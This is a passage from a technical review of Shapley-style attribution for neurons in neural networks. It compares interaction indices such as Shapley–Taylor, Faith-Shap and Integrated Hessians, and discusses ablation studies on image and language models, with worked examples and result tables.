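| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 |

The last column adds up the scores that remain when one neuron is ablated. The true output is then 0, but the remaining neurons' individual Shapley values add up to 2/3.

The first three rules build on the pairwise interaction from the two-player game, now measured while some set T of other neurons is on:

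Iᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index fuses i and j into one player, puts the players in random order and averages Iᵢⱼ(T) over the sets T that come before the fused pair. In abc, a and b interact only if c is already on, which happens in half of the orders. Grabisch and Roubens showed in 1999 that it is the only index that extends the Shapley value and satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive axiom. Under the recursive axiom, a pair's score is neuron i's Shapley value when j is always on minus i's Shapley value when j is always off.

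This is a natural measure of how much two neurons depend on each other, but it doesn't divide the total between single neurons and pairs. The single-neuron scores already sum to the total before the pair scores are added. Subtracting half of a neuron's pair scores from its Shapley value restores completeness, and in abc it gives each neuron −1/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that such corrected scores can be negative even when no neuron lowers the output.

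The Shapley–Taylor index gives each single neuron its effect alone. A pair gets the average of Iᵢⱼ(T) over random orders, where T is the set of neurons that come before both i and j. For the term abc, c comes before both a and b in a third of the orders, so the pair ab gets a third of the term. The index is the only one that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, completeness and an interaction distribution axiom. This last axiom forbids giving any part of a joint term to single neurons, so terms with three or more members go entirely to pairs. The axiom is based on the assumption that a neuron's own score should measure its effect alone.

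Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the scores as a fit. They look for single and pair scores whose sums come as close as possible to the output for every set of active neurons. A set of s neurons gets a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact there and makes the scores complete. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only weighted fit of its kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness. With single scores only, the same fit gives the Shapley value.

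For abc, let s be the score of each neuron and p the score of each pair. Completeness requires 3s + 3p = 1, so p = 1/3 − s. The fitted output is s with one neuron on and 2s + p = s + 1/3 with two on. The true output is 0 in both cases and the sets have equal weights, so the best s minimises s² + (s + 1/3)². This gives s = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

The negative score keeps the fitted output for two neurons from being too high, and doesn't mean that a neuron lowers the output. So Faith-Shap is open to the same objection as the corrected Shapley interaction index, with which it agrees for three neurons. Its scores work as coefficients for predicting outputs, not as credit in the ordinary sense.

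Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues proposed, is the closest of the four to Aumann–Shapley attribution. It applies integrated gradients twice, first to score neuron i and then to divide that score among all the neurons. With a baseline of zero, the score of a pair is

Hᵢⱼ = 2hᵢhⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²G/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ (st × h) ds dt.

Integrated Hessians sets neuron i's single score to the part of its Aumann–Shapley score that i itself contributes. The rule satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness. But *Distributing Synergy Functions* points out that it gives single neurons part of an interaction that belongs wholly to a pair. For F = ab, the pair gets 1/2 and each neuron gets 1/4, although neither neuron has any effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by assigning each term that involves one or two neurons entirely to that neuron or pair. They use Integrated Hessians only for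 terms with three or more neurons, so the scores for abc stay the same.

In a ReLU network, interactions arise only at the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so a numerical calculation of the integral would miss them. For AND computed as max(a + b − 1, 0), it would give a and b an interaction score of 0 unless one first replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

### How much of the layer is on

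The first three rules differ for pairs only in how they weight the states of the other neurons. Suppose each other neuron is on with probability x, independently, and let Iᵢⱼ(x) be the expected interaction of the pair. Each rule then gives the pair the score

∫₀¹ w(x) × Iᵢⱼ(x) dx.

Dhamdhere and colleagues derive this form for the Shapley–Taylor index, and Tsai and colleagues give it for the other two. We can easily work out from the weights how each rule treats a term with m ≥ 3 members.

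| Rule | Weight w(x) | Share of each pair of members | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1/(m − 1) | 1/m |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 2(1 − x) | 2/(m(m − 1)) | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 6x(1 − x) | 6/(m(m + 1)) | −2(m − 2)/(m(m + 1)) |

The Shapley–Taylor index gives most weight to states in which the layer is nearly off, Faith-Shap to states in which about half of it is on, and the Shapley interaction index weights all levels equally. For ordinary products, Integrated Hessians also weights the levels, with weight −2x ln x at level x, which peaks at about x = 0.37. In a product of m neurons, it gives each pair 2/m² and each neuron 1/m².

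The square detector from the constructed networks has a single term with four members, one for each edge. Each of its six pairs of edges scores 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 1/6 under Shapley–Taylor and 3/10 under Faith-Shap. If one edge is ablated, the true output is 0. The remaining scores add up to 1/2 under Shapley–Taylor and 3/10 under Faith-Shap, compared with 3/4 when only single edges are scored. Pair scores therefore bring the estimate closer, but no set of scores for single edges and pairs can match a four-way product in every state.

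A harder case is a majority vote of three neurons, where the output is 1 if at least two are on. Each pair then has a term of 1, and the three together have a term of −2. Any two neurons have an interaction of 1 while the third is off and −1 while it is on. The Shapley interaction index weights these two states equally and gives every pair 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call unexpected. Shapley–Taylor puts more weight on the state where the third neuron is off, and gives each pair 1/3 and each single neuron 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this more sensible because majority is entirely a matter of interaction.

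But Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and it gives each neuron 1/3, which makes majority look like a plain average. This is the best available fit, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the neurons don't interact. Positive and negative effects cancel in the pair scores here, as they do in the single scores for exclusive-or.

Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours Faith-Shap. Eleven people produce nothing unless at least two take part. When they do, each person adds one unit and friction between each pair reduces output by 0.1 units, so all eleven produce 5.5. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people worked better together, even though each person after the second adds less than the one before. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which describes the output of groups of most sizes well. If the friction is 0.2 units per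 pair, the full group produces 0 and all the Shapley–Taylor scores are 0, even though every group of two to ten people produces something.

This happens because Shapley–Taylor takes each neuron's single score from one state, in which every other neuron is absent. That state may be a reasonable reference for a short sentence, where it leaves one word in place, but it is probably the least informative one for a layer with thousands of neurons. Ghorbani and Zou found that an image network has negligible performance when most of its filters are set to their means. If a layer behaves similarly, the single Shapley–Taylor scores will be close to zero and nearly all of the output will be attributed to pairs.

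Someone who plans to ablate two neurons from a working network needs their interaction at x = 1, where all the other neurons are on. Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and Integrated Hessians give that point zero weight, and the Shapley interaction index gives it no extra weight. So even if their axioms are good, all four can be poor guides to the effect of ablating both neurons.

### Dividing a term by how it builds up

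In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat each of these rules as a policy for distributing the function's terms among sets of neurons. When a term involves more neurons than any scored set, the rules differ in whether they give it only to the largest scored sets or also to smaller ones, and in whether they divide it equally or according to the form of the function. Shapley–Taylor divides such terms equally among pairs. Integrated Hessians divides them among single neurons and pairs, taking exponents into account.

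That allows a rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call Sum of Powers, which divides large terms only among pairs but takes account of exponents. For F = a²bc, Shapley–Taylor gives each of the three pairs 1/3, while Sum of Powers gives 3/8 to each pair that contains a and 1/4 to the pair of b and c. They doubt that there is a single best rule, because different sets of axioms each determine a different rule. They suggest rules like Shapley–Taylor for finding strong interactions of one particular size.

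Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, leave each term with its own set and ask only how to divide it among the members. They designed the method for counterfactuals, such as the changes that would turn a rejected loan application into an accepted one, but the calculation works for any baseline and actual values. For a pair, let r(t₁, t₂) be the joint part of the output when the two variables have moved fractions t₁ and t₂ of the way from their baselines:

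r(t₁, t₂) = G(t₁, t₂) − G(t₁, 0) − G(0, t₂) + G(0, 0).

This joint part is zero if either variable is at its baseline, and it equals the pair's term when both have moved all the way. Belahcen and Mussard cut each movement into m steps, treat each step as a player, compute the Shapley values of the steps and add them up for each variable. With m = 1, the result is the usual equal division. For a smooth function, as m grows, each share approaches

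∫₀¹ ∂r/∂tᵢ (t, t) dt.

This is the slicing argument for Aumann–Shapley attribution, applied to one term at a time. For x₁x₂², the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3. Because Aumann–Shapley attribution is linear, a neuron's shares across all the terms add up to its ordinary Aumann–Shapley score in the limit. The method therefore breaks that score down by which other neurons are involved, which the single score doesn't show.

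The case for dividing terms this way is weaker. Belahcen and Mussard call 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth for x₁x₂² and say that equal division has an irreducible bias. But their ground truth is the Aumann–Shapley integral, so the example shows only that their method converges to the rule it approximates.

They also suggest that the division gives more credit to a variable that enables an interaction early, which is doubtful. Suppose the joint effect switches on sharply when neuron 1 has moved 20% of the way, and from then on is proportional to neuron 2's activation. On the straight path, neuron 2 is also at 20% when the switch happens, so neuron 1 gets only 0.2 of the credit, even though it enabled the interaction early, and neuron 2 gets the remaining 0.8.

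Belahcen and Mussard found that Aumann-SHAP and equal division ranked the variables differently for 17 of 138 loan applicants (12.3%). In a heart disease model, cholesterol and two exercise-test measurements shared a joint term of 0.0103. Equal division gave cholesterol +0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gave it −0.0044. They call the positive score a sign error, but each score is correct under its own rule. Restoring any one of the three variables to its baseline removes the whole term, however it is divided.

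They also tested the scores against an outside criterion. Starting from a picture of a 1, they replaced pixels with those of a 7 in order of their scores. The classifier's probability for 7 reached one half after 4 pixels with Aumann-SHAP, 5 with equal division, and 14 when pixels were ranked by how much they changed. So for this picture, using either game-theoretic score made a large difference, but it hardly mattered which.

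### Negative interactions and completeness

The rules so far mostly keep completeness. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that one should give it up when players are redundant. They first rewrite the Shapley value as a player's effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with every other player, each measured in the presence of every possible set of the rest. For two players, this is

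φ₁ = v(1) − v(neither) + I/2.

Negative interactions therefore reduce a player's score. Chang and colleagues prove that all interactions are non-negative exactly when the game is convex, meaning that a player never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one contained in it. In such games every player has a reason to join the full group, and dividing its earnings makes sense. They argue that without convexity players lose this reason, and completeness makes capable players look unimportant.

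Their example has eight players, each either on or off:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Player 8 can produce 7 alone and player 4 can produce only 4. Yet player 8's Shapley value is 2.5 and player 4's is 3.25, because three other players can do nearly everything that player 8 does. Chang and colleagues propose a rule called Aggregated Positive Interactions, which sets every negative interaction to zero before adding the interactions up. Under this rule, player 8 gets 7 and player 4 gets 4.

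Whether the Shapley values are too low depends on what the scores are for. With all the players on, removing player 8 lowers the output by 1, and removing player 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value ranks the two players in the same order as these leave-one-out effects, while the new rule ranks them in the same order as what each can do alone. The first order looks more useful for pruning a network, and the second looks more useful for finding all the neurons that detect something, including spare copies.

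The new rule separates some cases that get the same Aumann–Shapley scores. Each neuron of an OR gate now gets 1 instead of 1/2. But the neurons of an AND gate still get 1/2, the same as the neurons of an average, and each neuron of an exclusive-or gate gets 1 even though the output is 0 when both are on.

The rule also violates linearity. If we reverse the sign of the OR gate's output, each neuron's effect alone becomes −1 and the interaction becomes +1, so each neuron scores −1/2. Researchers often score the difference between two answers, and under this rule the scores for "answer A minus answer B" wouldn't be the negatives of those for "answer B minus answer A". Chang and colleagues accept that removing negative interactions can misrepresent a variable's influence when decreases in the output matter too, and they suggest softer versions for such cases.

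The part of their argument about why players join doesn't apply to neurons, which don't choose to join. This weakens the usual economic defence of completeness for all games on neurons, convex or not. The remaining reason for completeness is practical, since complete scores add up to a known total.

### Scoring a group as one player

We can also handle joint effects by scoring a group of neurons as a single player. The group's Shapley value is usually not the sum of its members' Shapley values. In abc, each neuron gets 1/3, so a and b together get 2/3. If we merge them into one player, the game has two players, both necessary, and the merged player gets 1/2.

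Zheng and colleagues trace such conflicts to terms that include some members of the group but not others. They define the score of a group S as

sum of (|S|/|T|) × a(T) over all sets T that contain the whole of S,

counting AND and OR terms alike. Suppose a model has one term for variables 1 to 4, one for variables 1 and 2, and one for variables 2 to 4. The group of variables 1 and 2 gets half of the first term and all of the second. The members' Shapley values add up to the same amount plus a third of the last term, which includes variable 2 without variable 1.

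This definition measures how far the group acts as a unit, not how much it contributes. If F = a + b, no term contains both neurons, so the pair scores 0 even though it produces the entire output. For abc, the definition gives a and b 2/3 together, which is consistent with their individual scores, whereas merging them into one player gives a score that conflicts with those. Zheng and colleagues use measures based on this decomposition to judge whether a group, such as the parts of a word, is a sensible unit to score. That seems a better use for the decomposition than dividing credit.

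Aumann–Shapley attribution avoids the conflict between merged and separate scores. All neurons rise together along the straight path, so replacing two of them with one shared variable leaves the path unchanged, and the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Merging a and b in abc, for example, gives a squared variable with a score of 2/3. This is useful for neurons because an image filter can be counted as one neuron or as thousands, one for each location, and its total score is the same either way. But the score still doesn't measure the effect of ablating the group, since ablating a and b together removes all of the output.

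### When the players are neurons

Researchers have mostly tested these rules on words, pixels and columns of tables. Tsai and colleagues, for instance, scored pairs of words in film reviews. In "I have never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818. The algebra is the same for neurons, but several things change in practice.

Some interactions between inputs don't appear as interactions between neurons, because lower layers have already combined the inputs. If a neuron responds specifically to "never forgot", then from that layer on, the joint effect of the two words is the effect of one neuron. Interactions between neurons depend only on the part of the network above the cut, so we can't use interactions between inputs in their place.

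Setting a random half of a layer's neurons to baseline may also produce a state unlike anything the later layers have received, whereas a review with a few words missing is still more or less text. The on–off rules average over many such states. Integrated Hessians needs only states on the straight path, but it needs second derivatives there.

The largest change in going from words to neurons is the number of sets. Fifteen words form 105 pairs, while a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Measuring every pair's interaction in just one state of the other neurons takes one run per pair, plus about 10,000 runs for the single neurons. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 14 hours for one input, and the triples would take more than five years.

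An exact index takes much more computation, since it averages over all 2ⁿ sets of players. Sampling helps when there are few players. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

| Data | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor index | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 15 words | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
| Bank marketing, 17 features | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

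Faith-Shap needed fewer runs because each run informs the whole fit. It also added a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. But for 10,000 neurons the fit has about 50 million unknown scores, and it would need a similar number of runs unless very few pairs interact. Aumann-SHAP is also limited by its computation, which grows as k(m + 1)ᵏ for m steps and k neurons in a term. This is manageable for pairs and triples but not for large groups, and someone still has to choose which groups to divide.

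Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the work by using integrated gradients to select a small set of influential inputs and then scoring interactions only within that set. The same shortcut could be used for a layer, but it relies on the single scores that the interactions are supposed to correct. Both neurons of an exclusive-or gate score zero, so they would be dropped. Selecting by leave-one-out effects would keep them but drop both neurons of an OR gate. Keeping neurons that meet either criterion would handle both gates, but would still miss neurons that matter only as part of larger redundant groups, where each single score is small because many neurons share the credit.

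## Ablation tests of individual neuron scores

Researchers test neuron scores by removing neurons from a trained network and comparing the effects with the scores. If they remove one neuron at a time, the best possible score is the leave-one-out effect. In an OR gate where both leave-one-out effects are 0, this test would count Shapley values of ½ as errors. Researchers can use this test to find scores that have little to do with the output, but it can't show whether the leave-one-out effect is the right measure of contribution. Removing groups of neurons is a fairer test, because none of the competing scores is defined as the effect of removing, say, ten neurons together.

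### Removing one neuron at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet photographs, using an image network with 5,484 filters in the layers they examined. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, silenced each in turn by setting its bias to minus infinity, and measured the drop in the predicted label's score. They repeated this with three other neuron scores in place of conductance, and ran a similar comparison on a network that classifies reviews by sentiment.

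| Score | Correlation with ablation, image network | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation did badly because it doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses a neuron's output. Gradient times activation beat conductance in both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warned that the test artificially favours it, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient.

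The warning is right that both quantities hold the other filters at their actual activations. But they can still differ, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change and silencing a filter is a large one. In one of Dhamdhere and colleagues' examples, a neuron's activation is 2 and the next step caps it at 1. The slope is zero there, so gradient times activation is 0, while ablation lowers the output by 1 and the conductance is 1. If single filters often saturated like this, gradient times activation would have correlated poorly. Its correlation of 0.99 suggests that the sentiment network responds almost linearly to each filter when the others are left unchanged.

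The filters may still contribute jointly. The product ab, for example, is linear in each neuron when the other is fixed, but its whole output is a joint effect of the two. Correlation can also hide joint effects. If every filter belonged to an AND pair, each filter's conductance would be exactly half its ablation effect, and the two measures would still correlate perfectly.

Part of conductance's disadvantage may come from the baseline. Ablation sets a filter's activation to zero, whereas conductance measures the effect of changing the activation from its value on a baseline input, such as a black picture, and that value may not be zero. Suppose the output is 2h, where h is the filter's activation, and h is 1 on the black picture and 3 on the photograph. Ablation lowers the output by 6 and gradient times activation is 6, but the conductance is 4, even though the filter doesn't interact with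 any others.

In a second experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to choose filters for a new linear classifier to tell five labels apart. Over four sets of labels, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 56.9% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 87.8% and 84.4%. However, a filter can carry information about a label even if the original network doesn't use that information, so this test doesn't measure contribution.

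Later work on language models has often used the score that takes less computation. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with a one-pass estimate of the effect of zeroing a neuron, because integration takes several passes per example and the models have 4 to 20 billion parameters. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scores by the share of a million prompts that the resulting groups of neurons could explain in causal tests. Standardised activation times gradient reached 9.04% and the gradient alone 6.31%. Three scores based only on activation reached between 2.5% and 2.8%, so activation again performed poorly, as it had in 2018 on a much smaller scale.

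### Predicting the effect of removing a group

If neurons contributed separately, the sum of a group's scores would equal the drop in output from ablating the group. Complete scores always pass this test for the whole layer, and leave-one-out effects always pass it for single neurons, so the test is informative only for groups larger than one neuron and smaller than the whole layer.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran such a test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image and set them to their black-image values, the same baseline the scores used. They then compared the sum of the removed neurons' scores with the change in the top digit's score relative to the average over all digits. They also tested DeepLIFT, an older method that divides up the difference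 between the outputs for two inputs using fixed rules for each kind of layer.

| Score | Mean absolute error, first layer | Mean absolute error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance (100 steps) | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient times change from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, one rule throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The error of conductance was 1.8 times as large in the first layer as in the second. This fits the suspicion that early neurons work more in combination, but the raw errors can't establish it, because removing a tenth of the first layer may change the output more. In that case, the relative errors could be equal.

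DeepLIFT's default rules lowered the error by 43% in the second layer but only 8% in the first. DeepLIFT also scores neurons individually, so much of the error in the second layer came from the choice of score. In the first layer, none of the four scores did much better than the rest. Joint effects that single scores can't capture could explain this, but one group per image isn't enough to tell, because some set of scores will always fit a single group exactly.

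Integrating along a path made almost no difference here. In a ReLU network with negligible biases, brightening an image from black scales every activation by the same factor and leaves the gradients unchanged, so conductance and gradient times change give the same scores. That may explain why the two methods performed almost equally, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise against expecting the same result in other networks.

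### Removing the highest-scored neurons

Most group tests are less demanding and check only whether removing the neurons with the highest scores does the most damage. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for only 5 photographs. Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't report the same test for gradient times activation, the closest competitor. A label can also change after a small drop in its score if the runner-up's score was close.

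Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that matter across a whole dataset. They estimated the Shapley values of Inception-v3's filters by removing filters in random orders and recording the change in accuracy on 128 random images. They used two shortcuts to reduce the computation. First, they stopped each order once the network had failed. Second, because they only needed to identify the top 100 filters, they kept a confidence interval for each filter's score and continued sampling only the filters whose interval included the hundredth-highest score. On a smaller network, the second shortcut needed 8.7% of the usual samples and ranked the filters almost identically.

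Removing the ten highest-scored filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30, fewer than one in 500 of the network's filters, reduced it to chance. Removing 20 filters at random had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance, the same loss of accuracy required removing about twice as many.

The two methods in this comparison differ in more than their attribution rules. Ghorbani and Zou averaged conductance over 100 images but estimated Shapley values from 25,000. Conductance also divides a label's score, whereas their Shapley values divide accuracy and are computed with the same mean replacement as the test. In a smaller experiment, both methods used 25 images of carousels. Removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy on that class to 8% with Shapley values and 40% with conductance. So the amount of data probably doesn't explain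 the whole gap, but the choice to divide accuracy still might.

They also reported that the two methods took similar amounts of computation, 21 hours on 100 machines for Shapley values and 19 for conductance. But they computed conductance separately for each filter, which by their count took roughly 46 million gradient calculations. Shrikumar and colleagues' shortcut would have scored every filter in 5,000, using 50 steps for each of 100 images.

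The experiment also provides strong evidence against treating the scores as additive. Inception-v3 loses nearly all its accuracy when about 10% of its filters are removed at random. Because the scores are complete, a random tenth of the filters accounts on average for a tenth of the total, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Adding the scores therefore underestimates the damage almost tenfold, as it would with any other complete score. The network must need some groups of filters even though it can do without any one filter in them. Part of the drop may occur because accuracy can collapse after a moderate change in the label scores, and part because replacing the outputs of 1,700 filters with their means puts the network in unusual states.

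The early collapse also limits how well these scores detect redundancy. Suppose a filter has one backup, so accuracy falls only when both are removed. The filter receives credit only in orders where the backup is removed first and both are removed before the network stops working. If the network stops working after a tenth of the filters are removed, the chance of such an order is about 0.1²/2, or 0.005. A filter with the same effect and no backup has a 0.1 chance of receiving credit, 20 times as high. In an isolated OR gate, by contrast, each neuron's Shapley value is half that of a neuron that produces the same output with no backup.

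The damage from removing filters also depends on how the network was trained. Ghorbani and Zou trained a face-recognition network while randomly disabling half of its filters, which encourages redundancy. The network withstood the removal of almost half its filters when the lowest-scored went first, but removing the 30 highest-scored still ruined it.

### From small networks to Mixtral

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to several kinds of network in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, calling it multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. Like Ghorbani and Zou, they sampled random orders, but they set removed neurons to zero. They began with digit classifiers that had 200 hidden neurons, trained with and without a penalty on large weights.

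| Training | Accuracy after removing the top 40 neurons | Effect of removing the bottom 160 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on weights | Chance level | None |
| Without a penalty | 50% | Slight decrease |

The scores seem to describe the penalised networks well, since the 40 neurons that accounted for all of the performance also had the high scores. But this is an easy test, because most of the other neurons contributed nothing, and any score that gives zero to such neurons would have identified them.

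The largest model in the study was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. Each expert is a complete MLP with thousands of neurons, and a router selects two experts per layer for every token (a word or part of one). The players in this game were the 256 experts, so the results don't show whether Shapley values work for single neurons in a model this large. Even with only 256 players, 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

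Dixit and colleagues ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and then tested the model on school mathematics problems, where it solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert reduced it by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking carried over to this related task, though it was imperfect among the lowest-ranked experts. Removing the lowest one slightly raised accuracy, while removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average.

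Results from the first layer show more directly why a ranking isn't enough. Removing one expert there reduced average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, while removing all seven others had no significant effect. Dixit and colleagues concluded that some experts are redundant, and acknowledged that individual contributions can't reveal this dependence. They left scoring pairs to future work.

### Keeping a small set of neurons

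An ablation test can also keep the highest-scored neurons and remove all the others. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. They used four sentence patterns, from "The parents are" to sentences in which another noun or a relative clause comes between subject and verb. For each pattern, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit, made up of the highest-scored neurons, on 40 other pairs. A circuit was good if the model still preferred the correct verb when they set all other neurons to their means, and lost that preference when they ablated the circuit itself.

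Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list with few entries active at once. Researchers had generally assumed that features would give smaller circuits than neurons. When the team used integrated gradients to choose both, the neuron circuits did have to be somewhat larger. When they used the RelP rule instead, the gap closed, and a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both parts of the test almost perfectly.

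RelP multiplies a neuron's change in activation by a gradient taken in a simplified copy of the model, where attention weights and most other nonlinear parts are fixed at their values for the current input. Where an MLP multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient so that each signal receives half the credit. This keeps the scores complete. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

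RelP therefore still has to divide joint effects, and it does so by convention. It splits the credit for a product equally between the factors, which agrees with the Shapley value of an AND gate. But an attention block multiplies the information it moves by weights that determine where the information comes from. RelP treats these weights as constants and gives all the credit to the information, so a neuron that matters only because it directs attention gets no credit through the weights.

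The result doesn't count against Aumann–Shapley attribution either, because Arora and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients, read literally, gives the leave-one-out effect. They call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. The experiment does suggest that the score closest to the effect of ablating a single neuron isn't necessarily the best for choosing a group of neurons.

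RelP's advantage was also smaller on coarser units. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, RelP and a simple one-pass gradient estimate both had an average error of 0.08 over five tasks. Two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

In a further case study, Arora and colleagues traced how the model's chat version answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons for that question and sorted 23 of them into six groups by apparent meaning. Rescaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer, but rescaling the sixth, which seemed to represent the concept of a state, did not. High scores therefore didn't guarantee that changing a group of neurons would alter the answer.

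### Driving an output and being useful

A neuron can contribute a lot to a model's answer and still make the model worse. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, scored neurons by their effect on the model's highest output score, whether or not that output was correct. They then removed the highest-scored neurons from one layer. In Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 44.9% to 49.7%, and accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions by 7.6 percentage points. Removing random neurons generally didn't help.

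Ali and colleagues suspect that these neurons exploit patterns specific to the training data. They chose the layer and the number of neurons by searching for the combination that worked best on ten examples, and they expected pruning other layers to do harm. So a high score doesn't generally mean that a neuron is harmful. But the result undermines tests that score neurons by one quantity, such as the predicted label's score, and judge them by another, such as accuracy. A score may correctly measure a neuron's effect on the output even if removing that neuron raises accuracy.

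### The choice of replacement

The result of an ablation test also depends on what replaces the neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network outputs its square. Setting the activation to zero, which is also its mean, lowers the output from 1 to 0. Replacing it with its value on a random input changes nothing, because the square is always 1. Both results are correct, because the output depends on the activation's magnitude, which only the first test changes, and not on its sign.

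Li and Janson measured how much this matters for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small. They compared several replacements against activations from the same prompt with different names. Changing the names removes the relevant information and leaves most of the context intact. They consider using these activations the best of the earlier methods when suitable prompts exist.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with the changed-names test |
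|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Value on a random input | 0.828 |
| Constant that increases the loss least | 0.907 |

Zero ablation therefore exaggerates the importance of components and also ranks them noticeably differently from the other methods. An attribution rule that predicted zero ablation perfectly would score no higher than 0.590 on the changed-names test. The early results are hard to compare with later ones because Dhamdhere and colleagues set filters to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou replaced them with their means.

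The value used to replace an ablated component also affects circuit size. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required more attention heads and MLPs than mean ablation to maintain good performance. This is probably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt later ones, so the search has to keep it. A component may therefore be included in a circuit because replacing it does damage, even if it contributes nothing to the task.

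Comparisons between attribution rules may depend less on the ablation value than estimates of a single component's importance do. Arora and colleagues repeated their agreement test, ablating to zero instead of the mean and using a zero baseline for the scores, and RelP still found better circuits than integrated gradients.

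## Measurements of interaction at different depths

In the constructed networks, interaction sometimes grew towards the input and sometimes towards the output, so only measurements can tell which layers of a trained network have more of it. Several studies seem to provide such measurements, but they measured three different quantities:

- Label synergy is information about the correct label that one can get only by observing several neurons together.
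- Causal interaction is the part of the neurons' joint effect on the output that isn't the sum of their separate effects.
- Input interaction is a joint effect of several inputs, such as words or patches of a picture, that a layer's activations already encode.

Each can occur without the others. Suppose the label y and an irrelevant disturbance r are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Neuron p has activation y + r, neuron q has activation r, and the network outputs p − q. Neuron q alone carries no information about the label. Neuron p reveals the label only when its activation is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, so it carries half a bit. Together they carry the whole bit, so the other half bit is synergy. But the output is linear in p and q, so they don't interact causally.

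| Network | Label synergy | Causal interaction | Input interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = y + r and q = r; the output is p − q | ½ bit | 0 | 0 |
| a and b both copy the label y; the output is ab | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One neuron computes x₁x₂, which is also the label and the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only causal interaction directly affects Aumann–Shapley scores. Once the baseline is fixed, the scores depend on the slopes of G between the baseline and the actual activations, not on how the activations vary with the label over a dataset. Input interaction at a layer comes from the part of the network below the cut, and G is the part above it.

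### Information about the label

Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on three sets of pictures. The networks for digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST) had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the network for photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) had four hidden layers of 250 to 500 neurons. They calculated how much information each neuron's on–off state gives about the label, set neurons to zero in that order, and averaged the results over 35 to 50 training runs.

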